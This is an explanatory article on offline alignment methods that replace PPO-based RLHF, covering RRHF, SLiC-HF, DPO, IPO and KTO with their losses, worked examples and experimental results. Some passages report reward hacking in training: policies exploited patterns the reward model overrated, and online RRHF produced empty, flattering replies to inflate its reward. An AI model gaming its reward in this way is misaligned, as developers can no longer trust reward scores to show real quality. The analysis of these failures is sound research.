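# From PPO to direct preference optimization: offline alignment methods, 2023 to 2024

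## Why did researchers want to replace PPO, and what did they try first?

Offline alignment methods train a language model on human preferences using a fixed set of responses collected before training starts. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Researchers developed these methods as alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and in particular to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that most RLHF systems used. PPO worked, but it needed a lot of computation and was hard to get right, and from April 2023 several groups published alternatives.

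A pre-trained language model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of internet text, which is different from answering a user well. RLHF narrows that gap. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train models that summarize Reddit posts, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied much the same method to a general assistant, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

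### The RLHF pipeline

The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. InstructGPT's SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the SFT model generates two or more responses to the same prompt, and a labeler marks which is better. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so one prompt gave 6 to 36 pairs.

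Developers then fit a reward model to these pairs. This is a separate network, usually a copy of the SFT model whose last layer outputs a single score $r(x,y)$ in place of a next token. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

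Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training minimizes the negative log of the probability that the reward model gives to the labelers' actual choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The labels are also noisy; InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

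The last step trains the language model itself, which researchers call the policy and write as $\pi_\theta$, because it amounts to a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The aim is a high expected reward without straying too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

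The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalized. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and from drifting towards text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores are unreliable.

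### What PPO does, and what it costs

Generating text means picking discrete tokens, so developers cannot differentiate this objective directly and follow the gradient. They instead use reinforcement learning, which samples text from the policy, scores it, and makes high-scoring text more likely.

In PPO the policy first writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. A fourth network, the value model (or critic), predicts at each token how much reward to expect from that point on. Subtracting this expectation from what the response actually earned gives an estimate of the "advantage", $\hat{A}$, which says whether a token turned out better or worse than usual. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others, but it limits each step. If $\rho$ is the ratio of a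 token's new probability to its probability when the policy wrote it, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective further. The policy then generates a new batch and the cycle repeats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, attributes PPO's early dominance to its ability to use a learned reward while limiting how far the policy drifted.

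PPO normally keeps all four networks in memory at once, training the policy and value models while the reward and reference models stay frozen. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues at Microsoft found in *Efficient RLHF* (2023) that PPO needs more than three times the memory of SFT. They estimated that a 7-billion-parameter (7B) Llama model would need 220 gigabytes, when one of their graphics cards held 80. They ran no experiments with full PPO because of the resources it required, and instead used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

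Sampling is slow as well. Even with LoRA, each sample took 17.23 seconds of inference and only 1.52 seconds of weight updates. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHFSpec*, put generation at more than 68.4% of total RLHF time. A model generates its response one token at a time, and a few long responses can hold up a whole batch while most of the hardware sits idle. Developers can't generate all the responses in advance, because each update changes the policy and PPO needs samples from the current one. Sampling still takes much of the time in more recent training of reasoning models. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which it took roughly 70% to over 90% of step time, and measured 49% to 58% themselves on shorter responses.

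PPO was also hard to tune, which gave groups with limited patience or hardware good reason to look for alternatives. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) ran a plain version of PPO on a 7B model. The reward score rose and the training loss settled, but human raters and GPT-4 did not find the answers correspondingly better. The policy had found patterns that the reward model overrated, and its responses had grown longer and more uniform. Because reward and loss did not reveal the problem, the researchers had to track response length, KL divergence and perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to a language model). They found a stable configuration after comparing many implementation choices.

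### RRHF: ranking in place of reinforcement

*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), published in April 2023 by researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University, introduced one of the first such alternatives, "Rank Responses to align Human Feedback". Using an idea from research on summarization, the method ranks several responses to a prompt by quality and trains the model until its probabilities follow that order.

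The policy scores response $y_i$ by its average log-probability per token,

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log P_\pi\big(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t}\big)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length in tokens. Without the division, long responses would score badly just for being long. Given rewards $r_i$ that rank the responses, the ranking loss adds up every case in which the policy finds a worse response more likely than a better one:

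$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i<r_j}\max\big(0,\;p_i-p_j\big)$$

If the worse of two responses scores $-1.0$ and the better one $-1.2$, the policy ranks them in the wrong order, and the loss is $-1.0-(-1.2)=0.2$. Training pushes the two scores towards each other until they cross, at which point this loss is zero and the pair no longer contributes a gradient to it. The loss does not depend on the size of the gap in reward. RRHF adds an ordinary SFT loss on the best-ranked response, with equal weight, so that the model learns to write that response as well as rank it.

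RRHF needs no value model, because the responses serve as baselines for one another. The researchers also dropped the KL penalty, arguing that the model samples its responses once, before training, and doesn't keep generating new ones to raise its reward. Because sampling and scoring are finished before training starts, the training run holds only one model in memory. By the researchers' count, RRHF adds 30 lines of code to an SFT script.

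They tested RRHF on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of dialogues with a chosen and a rejected reply to each. For every prompt they took these two replies and added four that the starting model had written. An existing reward model, trained on the same dataset, put the six in order. The best results came from Alpaca, a 7B Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions:

| Alpaca 7B | Average reward |
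|---|---|
| Before preference training | −1.18 |
| PPO | −1.03 |
| RRHF, diverse beam search | −1.03 |
| RRHF, top-p sampling | −0.96 |

Diverse beam search and top-p sampling are two ways of drawing varied responses from a model. RRHF scores the same as PPO or slightly higher. But the scores come from the reward model used to train both methods, and that model agreed with the human labels on only 68% of test pairs. The PPO run also used settings from a different 6B model.

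Human raters saw less difference between RRHF and PPO. Over 100 pairs, RRHF with diverse beam search had 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses against PPO. That is close to a draw, especially since raters agreed on only 57.7% of the pairs they judged in common. Yuan and colleagues write that RRHF outperforms PPO here, but the word in their abstract, "comparable", is more accurate. RRHF did badly in later comparisons with other methods.

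The same experiments showed how much RRHF depends on the quality of the responses it trains on. A trained model's average reward ended up close to that of the best response in each training set, so the researchers described the method as learning from "best-of-n" sampling, which means drawing several answers and keeping the best. When they trained Alpaca only on the dataset's own chosen and rejected replies, its average reward fell to −1.31. The reward model scored those replies lower, on average, than what Alpaca already wrote.

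Sampling new responses during training made higher rewards possible but brought back PPO's problems. An online version of RRHF reached an average reward of 0.34, far above everything in the table, by producing cheerful, empty replies that thanked the user for their help. Adding a KL penalty fixed this and still gave an average reward of −0.86, better than PPO's, but required keeping both a reference model and a reward model.

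### SLiC-HF: a margin, and two sources of pairs

In May 2023 a group at Google published a close relative. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted sequence likelihood calibration, a technique that had trained models to favour outputs resembling a reference text, and put human preference in the place of resemblance. For each pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\;\delta-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log P_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log P_\theta(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)$$

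With the margin $\delta$ set to 1, as in the experiments, the first term reaches zero only when the chosen response is at least about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one, so ranking the two correctly is not enough. As written, the formula compares whole responses without dividing by length. The second term is an SFT loss with weight $\lambda$, whose target is either a human-written summary or the best of the model's own samples. It keeps the model near its starting point, much as the KL penalty does in PPO, but doesn't require a second copy of the weights.

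The method has two variants, which differ in where the pairs come from. SLiC-HF "direct" uses the human comparisons unchanged, even though other models wrote the responses. SLiC-HF "sample-rank" uses the SFT model to generate eight candidates per prompt and a second trained model to rank them. The second model can be a reward model, which scores one summary at a time, or a ranking model, which compares two summaries and picks the better one. The ranking model matched human choices slightly more often, 73.2% of the time against 71.3%.

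Sample-rank generated around 800,000 summaries in these experiments, compared with about a million in OpenAI's PPO run. But because every candidate comes from the same frozen model, generation can run in parallel before training, and training then needs roughly a quarter of the memory that PPO needs for model weights.

Zhao and colleagues compared SLiC-HF with PPO using the Reddit data and published model summaries of Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI. They did not re-implement PPO, which they called non-trivial; *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later documented a full reproduction of OpenAI's pipeline. Human raters preferred a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model, trained with an 11B ranking model, to OpenAI's 6B PPO model by 66% to 34%. When an 11B reward model replaced the ranking model in training, the result was 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant.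 Before any preference training, raters had also preferred Google's SFT model to OpenAI's by 56% to 44%, again without significance, so there is no sign that the reward-model version improved more than PPO did.

Differences in summary length make even the stronger result harder to interpret. The SLiC-HF summaries averaged 37 to 38 words and the PPO summaries 33, and raters tend to prefer summaries that cover more. Among summaries of similar length, SLiC-HF and PPO did about equally well. That is still a good result for a model an eighth the size of the PPO model, though it relied on a larger judge and the two models had different architectures.

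Human raters never compared the direct variant with PPO. Its loss fell as expected during training, but its summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. The researchers suspected that the preference pairs were the cause, because they contain text unlike anything their own model would write. They got a usable model by stopping at the checkpoint that the ranking model scored highest. Its summaries averaged 41 words, against 24 for the SFT model, and the ranking model preferred them to the human-written ones 83% of the time, compared with 86% for the sample-rank variant.

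### What still depended on a scoring model

Three properties of these methods are easy to confuse: using no reinforcement learning, using no separate reward model, and using only responses collected before training. In the table, a "scoring model" is any separate network that scores responses, singly or in pairs.

| Method | Reinforcement learning | Scoring model | New responses during training |
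|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RRHF, main experiments | No | Yes | No |
| RRHF, online version | No | Yes | Yes |
| SLiC-HF sample-rank | No | Yes | No |
| SLiC-HF direct | No | Only to pick a checkpoint | No |

The versions that compared well with PPO in human evaluations, RRHF with diverse beam search and SLiC-HF sample-rank, did not use reinforcement learning, but both still relied on a scoring model to rank responses. RRHF's loss can use human rankings directly, but the evidence for it comes mostly from machine rankings.

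Which method came first depends on the definition. If a method only has to avoid reinforcement learning, RRHF came first, a month before SLiC-HF. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert reserves the term "direct alignment algorithm" for methods that also train no intermediate reward model. On that basis he names SLiC-HF as technically the first modern one, though he notes that it did not catch on. Strictly, only the direct variant of SLiC-HF trains no reward model. DPO, which appeared later in the same month as SLiC-HF, trains none by design.

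## How does direct preference optimization work, and what did IPO change?

DPO removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford kept the RLHF objective of reward minus a KL penalty, but optimized it with an ordinary classification loss on preference pairs.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from a known result: for any reward function $r$, the RLHF objective has an exact solution. Rearranging its terms gives

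$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy is $\pi_r$, which brings the KL divergence to zero. This policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose there are only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the better one a probability of 73% when $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% when $\beta = 0.1$.

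This solution is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues got around the problem by solving the equation for the reward instead of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_r(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The sum is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in that difference the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. With the policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi_r$, each response is left with an implicit reward, which is beta times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model:

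$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The implicit reward is positive when the policy finds the response more likely than the reference model does. Putting implicit rewards into the loss that developers use to train reward models gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

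Training the policy therefore amounts to fitting a reward model expressed through the policy's own probabilities. In principle, restricting the reward to this form loses no generality. Two reward functions lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every family of reward functions related in this way includes one of the DPO form.

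During training, the policy and the reference model each compute the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and the loss is calculated from those four numbers. Training requires no reward model or value model, and the policy generates no text. The reference model is still necessary, but because its weights never change, developers can compute its log-probabilities once in advance.

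Ideally, the responses in the dataset come from the reference model. In public preference datasets, they often come from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference model, to bring the reference model closer to the data.

### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss shows which pairs matter most:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

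The second factor raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The first factor is a weight between 0 and 1. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the implicit rewards later put a pair in the wrong order by 4 points, its weight rises to 0.98, and if they put it in the right order by 4 points, the weight falls to 0.02. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that are still in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate. RRHF's ranking loss, by comparison, gives every misordered pair the same weight.

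An example with a beta of 0.1 shows how the loss behaves. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of a chosen response by 1 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. Their implicit rewards are then 0.1 and −0.3, which is a margin of 0.4, and the loss on the pair drops from 0.693 to 0.513. Now suppose that both log-probabilities fall instead, by 2 and by 6:

| | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Reward margin | Loss |
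|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +1 | −3 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| Both fall | −2 | −6 | 0.4 | 0.513 |

The last two rows have the same loss, but in the bottom row the chosen response has become about seven times less likely than before training. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making the response that people preferred less likely.

### Why chosen responses become less likely

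In practice, the chosen response often loses probability during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, because the lost probability must go to other responses. Once the decline starts, it tends to continue. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch (one pass through the data) kept losing it in each of the next three.

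The loss partly explains this. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero is enough to minimize the loss, whatever happens to the chosen response. Log-probabilities also have a ceiling of zero but no floor, so lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce the loss further than raising the chosen one's.

That explains why the probability of the chosen response need not rise, but not why it would fall. Razin and colleagues attribute the fall to how models represent text. They trained small models with DPO on a single prompt with responses one token long, which rules out most complications. In every setting, the probability of the preferred token fell at some point in training, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 and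 the probability of "Yes" rose. An update moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors that represent the two tokens. If the tokens are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remainder can point towards a token with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

The same thing can happen with full responses. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They prevented this by removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations. This worked better than adding an SFT loss on the chosen response, a common remedy that resembles the second term of SLiC-HF.

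Many displacements are harmless, however. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes" with a space in front. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found that after DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probabilities of most tokens had moved by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each response had typically lost about 10. A few outliers account for much of the fall, which helps to explain why models trained with DPO usually write better even as the chosen responses become less likely. Im and colleagues attribute the fall to the cancelled $Z(x)$, because without it nothing in the loss keeps the total probability of the two responses steady. When they added a penalty to keep that total steady, the chosen responses kept roughly their original likelihood.

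The likelihood of chosen responses is therefore a poor guide to whether training has worked. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained a speech model with DPO to prefer outside examples to its own output. Its word error rate fell from 3.87% to 3.27% when the examples were synthetic speech, but rose to 4.59% when they were human recordings. The examples became less likely by a similar amount in both cases. The risk is probably greatest where few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers in which DPO tended to weaken performance in mathematics and reasoning, and notes that such tasks have few correct responses.

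### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, and the simplest gave the clearest result. In it, GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs, so the true reward was known. The researchers made 22 training runs with several methods, varying how strongly each run held the policy to the reference model. Every 100 steps, they measured the reward and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. They needed both measurements because a policy can always earn more reward by drifting further.

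DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. By definition, no policy can earn more true reward at a given divergence than the exact optimum of the objective this version of PPO was trained to maximize, so PPO must have fallen well short of that optimum. The result is good evidence that DPO is easier to optimize than PPO, at least with these PPO settings.

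The second task was summarizing Reddit posts, using human preference data from Stiennon and colleagues. DPO and PPO both started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a 6B model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, even though the researchers had barely tuned DPO's beta. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate fell as low as the base GPT-J's, while DPO's held up much better.

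Human raters who compared the two directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. This lead is modest, since two raters agreed with each other on only 65% of these comparisons. In the same match-up, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when it was also asked which summary was more concise. With a simpler prompt, it chose them only 47% of the time and favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because it produced judgments closer to those of the human raters.

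The DPO paper also tested the DPO and PPO summarization models on news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. Against the reference summaries, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO won 26% at temperature 0. At temperature 0.25, DPO won 31% and PPO won 23%. Both models lost most comparisons, but DPO kept its advantage on the new kind of text.

The paper has no working PPO baseline for its third task, dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public model that others had trained with PPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, but found no prompt or temperature that made it beat the base version of Pythia-2.8B, the model they used for DPO. They instead compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling, which they called a rough proxy for PPO. DPO did about as well or better, and was the only practical method whose responses GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen ones. Best-of-128 is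 a demanding baseline, but it doesn't show what a well-tuned PPO run would have achieved.

The paper's direct evidence against PPO came from one artificial task and one real one, and none of its models had more than 6B parameters.

### Why near-certain preferences cancel the KL penalty

In October 2023, Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that the KL penalty in DPO can stop having any effect. They traced the problem to the Bradley-Terry model. If people prefer one response with probability $p$, that model requires a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gap is 1.4 for a preference of 80%, 4.6 for one of 99%, and infinite for a unanimous one. The optimal policy divides the gap by beta, but an infinite gap stays infinite however large beta is, so the losing response ends up with a probability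 of zero.

Most pairs in preference datasets have a single label, so a response that 80% of people would choose looks as if everyone would choose it. On such a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Beta affects how fast the policy moves away from the reference model but does not set a point where it should stop.

In theory, RLHF has the same weakness. Azar and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO share the same optimal policy whenever the reward-model loss has a minimum, even if human preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. With unanimous labels the loss has no minimum, and the two methods behave differently in practice. Developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits the data and assigns finite rewards, which a KL penalty can balance. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection, though stopping training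 early still helps.

### IPO: a target in place of a race

Azar and colleagues wrote down a general objective of which RLHF and DPO are special cases:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p^*$ is the true probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is whatever model produced the responses in the dataset, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives the optimal policy of both RLHF and DPO. Oddly, with this function, raising a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4 to the objective, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3.

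Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses $\Psi(q)=q$ instead, so the policy simply maximizes its chance of winning. That chance can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always counts for something. The method no longer relies on the Bradley-Terry model either. Like DPO, it turns into a loss on a fixed set of pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{\beta}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

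Dividing the implicit rewards by beta leaves the plain log-ratios. DPO training pushes the gap between them to be as large as possible, whereas IPO sets a target for the gap, which is 5 when beta is 0.1. In the earlier example, the chosen response rose by 1 and the rejected one fell by 3, a gap of 4, so the IPO loss is $(4-5)^2=1$. A gap of 6 has the same loss, and training would bring it back down toward 5. Like DPO, IPO depends only on the difference, so the gap would also be 4 if the chosen response fell by 2 and the rejected one fell by 6. Razin and colleagues found similar drops in the preferred token's probability when they repeated their single-token experiments with IPO.

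Azar and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a case that has only two possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and everyone prefers the first. Measured against a random draw from the two, the first response wins 75% of the time, since it ties with itself half the time, and the second wins 25%. The optimal IPO policy gives the first response a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$:

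| Beta | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |

With IPO, beta controls how far the policy moves, as it was meant to. With DPO it makes no difference to the final result.

The experiments in the IPO paper used choices among three or four options, with no language model. With three options and one comparison for each pair, DPO drove the overall winner's probability to 1 at every value of beta tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when beta was large. DPO also drove the probability of any option that never won a comparison towards zero. Azar and colleagues expected this second failure to be more common with real data, where a given response may appear only once. They left tests on language models to later work.

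### How IPO did on language models

Many of the same researchers published a first test in March 2024. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize text and used PaLM 2, a larger Google model, as the judge. With the best settings found for each method, IPO's summaries won 60.8% of comparisons with DPO's, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across training runs. The two methods behaved similarly at low values of beta, but IPO's performance fell faster at high values, as the theory predicts for a penalty that actually restrains the policy.

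However, these were online versions of both methods. The policy wrote new summaries throughout training and a separate 3B preference model labelled them, so both methods relied on a scoring model and neither used a fixed dataset. Calandriello and colleagues also ran the offline versions, which did clearly worse, but they note that their set-up strongly favoured online training. Their result supports IPO's loss function but is weaker evidence for IPO as an offline method.

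For offline training the evidence is closer to a tie. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained four models of 7B and 8B parameters with each method, using prompts from UltraFeedback, a large AI-labelled preference dataset. They report average scores on six benchmarks of instruction-following, reasoning and knowledge:

| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | IPO |
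|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, after SFT | 25.4 | 26.8 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, after SFT | 31.9 | 33.9 | 34.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.9 | 34.2 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 38.2 | 38.2 |

The methods never differ by more than half a point. Both methods slightly lowered the average on the two Instruct models, which had already been trained to follow instructions. These benchmarks mostly measure whether answers are correct, so they could easily miss a difference in how much people like the responses. Still, if DPO's overfitting did serious damage in ordinary training runs, some sign of it should probably appear here.

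IPO's fixed target also has a drawback. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows, IPO measures the target relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 8 higher than for the chosen one. At a beta of 0.1, IPO narrows that gap by 5 and stops, so the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher probability. A smaller beta would fix this pair, but it would also let the policy move further from the reference model on all the others.

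## What feedback do these methods need, and which models adopted them?

DPO and IPO learn from preference pairs, so someone has to compare two responses to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), at Contextual AI and Stanford University, described the method in *KTO*. Like DPO, KTO trains only on responses collected beforehand and uses no reinforcement learning or separate reward model.

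Businesses often collect good-or-bad labels in the course of ordinary work. Ethayarajh's company announcement, *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, gives the example of customer conversations that did or did not end in a sale. Businesses usually have to pay for comparisons, which cost more when the judge must be an expert.

An experiment in the KTO paper suggested that such simple labels might be enough. Ethayarajh and colleagues used an offline version of PPO's loss, with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. This method did as well as DPO on six of seven models and worse only on the largest, Llama-30B, but it was sensitive to its settings.

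### How KTO scores a single response

The Bradley-Terry model can't be applied to a single response, so KTO compares each response with a reference point. The idea comes from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under uncertainty. In this theory, people judge an outcome $z$ as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point $z_0$:

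$$v=\begin{cases}g^{\alpha} & \text{for a gain}\\ -\lambda\,|g|^{\alpha} & \text{for a loss}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with } g=z-z_0$$

In experiments with monetary gambles, the median values were $\alpha=0.88$ and $\lambda=2.25$. A $100 gain then has a value of about 58, and a $100 loss has a value of about −129.

The exponent made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced this curve with the logistic function, which also flattens out for large gains and losses. The outcome is the response's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$, as in DPO, and the loss is

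$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\beta z_0\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta z_0-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights for desirable and undesirable responses, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies. When both weights are 1, every example starts with a loss of 0.5. Training lowers the loss by moving desirable responses above the reference point and undesirable ones below it.

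In principle, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Suppose beta is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of a good response by 5. If $z_0$ stays at zero, the loss on that response falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If the policy has drifted enough that $z_0$ also rises to 5, the loss stays at 0.5. Moving away from the reference model in general therefore does not lower the loss, so the policy has to learn what sets good responses apart.

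Calculating the KL divergence properly would mean sampling from the policy, which is the slow step that offline methods avoid. KTO estimates it from the training batch by matching each prompt with the response to the next prompt:

$$\hat z_0=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\Big)$$

The last prompt in the batch gets the first response. A prompt's own response would be a poor choice because people often picked it as a clear example of good or bad, so its log-ratio is likely to be extreme. The estimate from mismatched pairs is biased, but it requires only one extra pass through the model. If the reference model has already had SFT on the same good responses, developers can skip the estimate and set $z_0$ to zero.

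The two weights compensate for unequal amounts of good and bad data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With ten bad responses for every good one, $\lambda_U$ would be 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. For tasks such as preventing toxic text, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight instead. The default settings weight gains and losses equally, so they don't include loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory.

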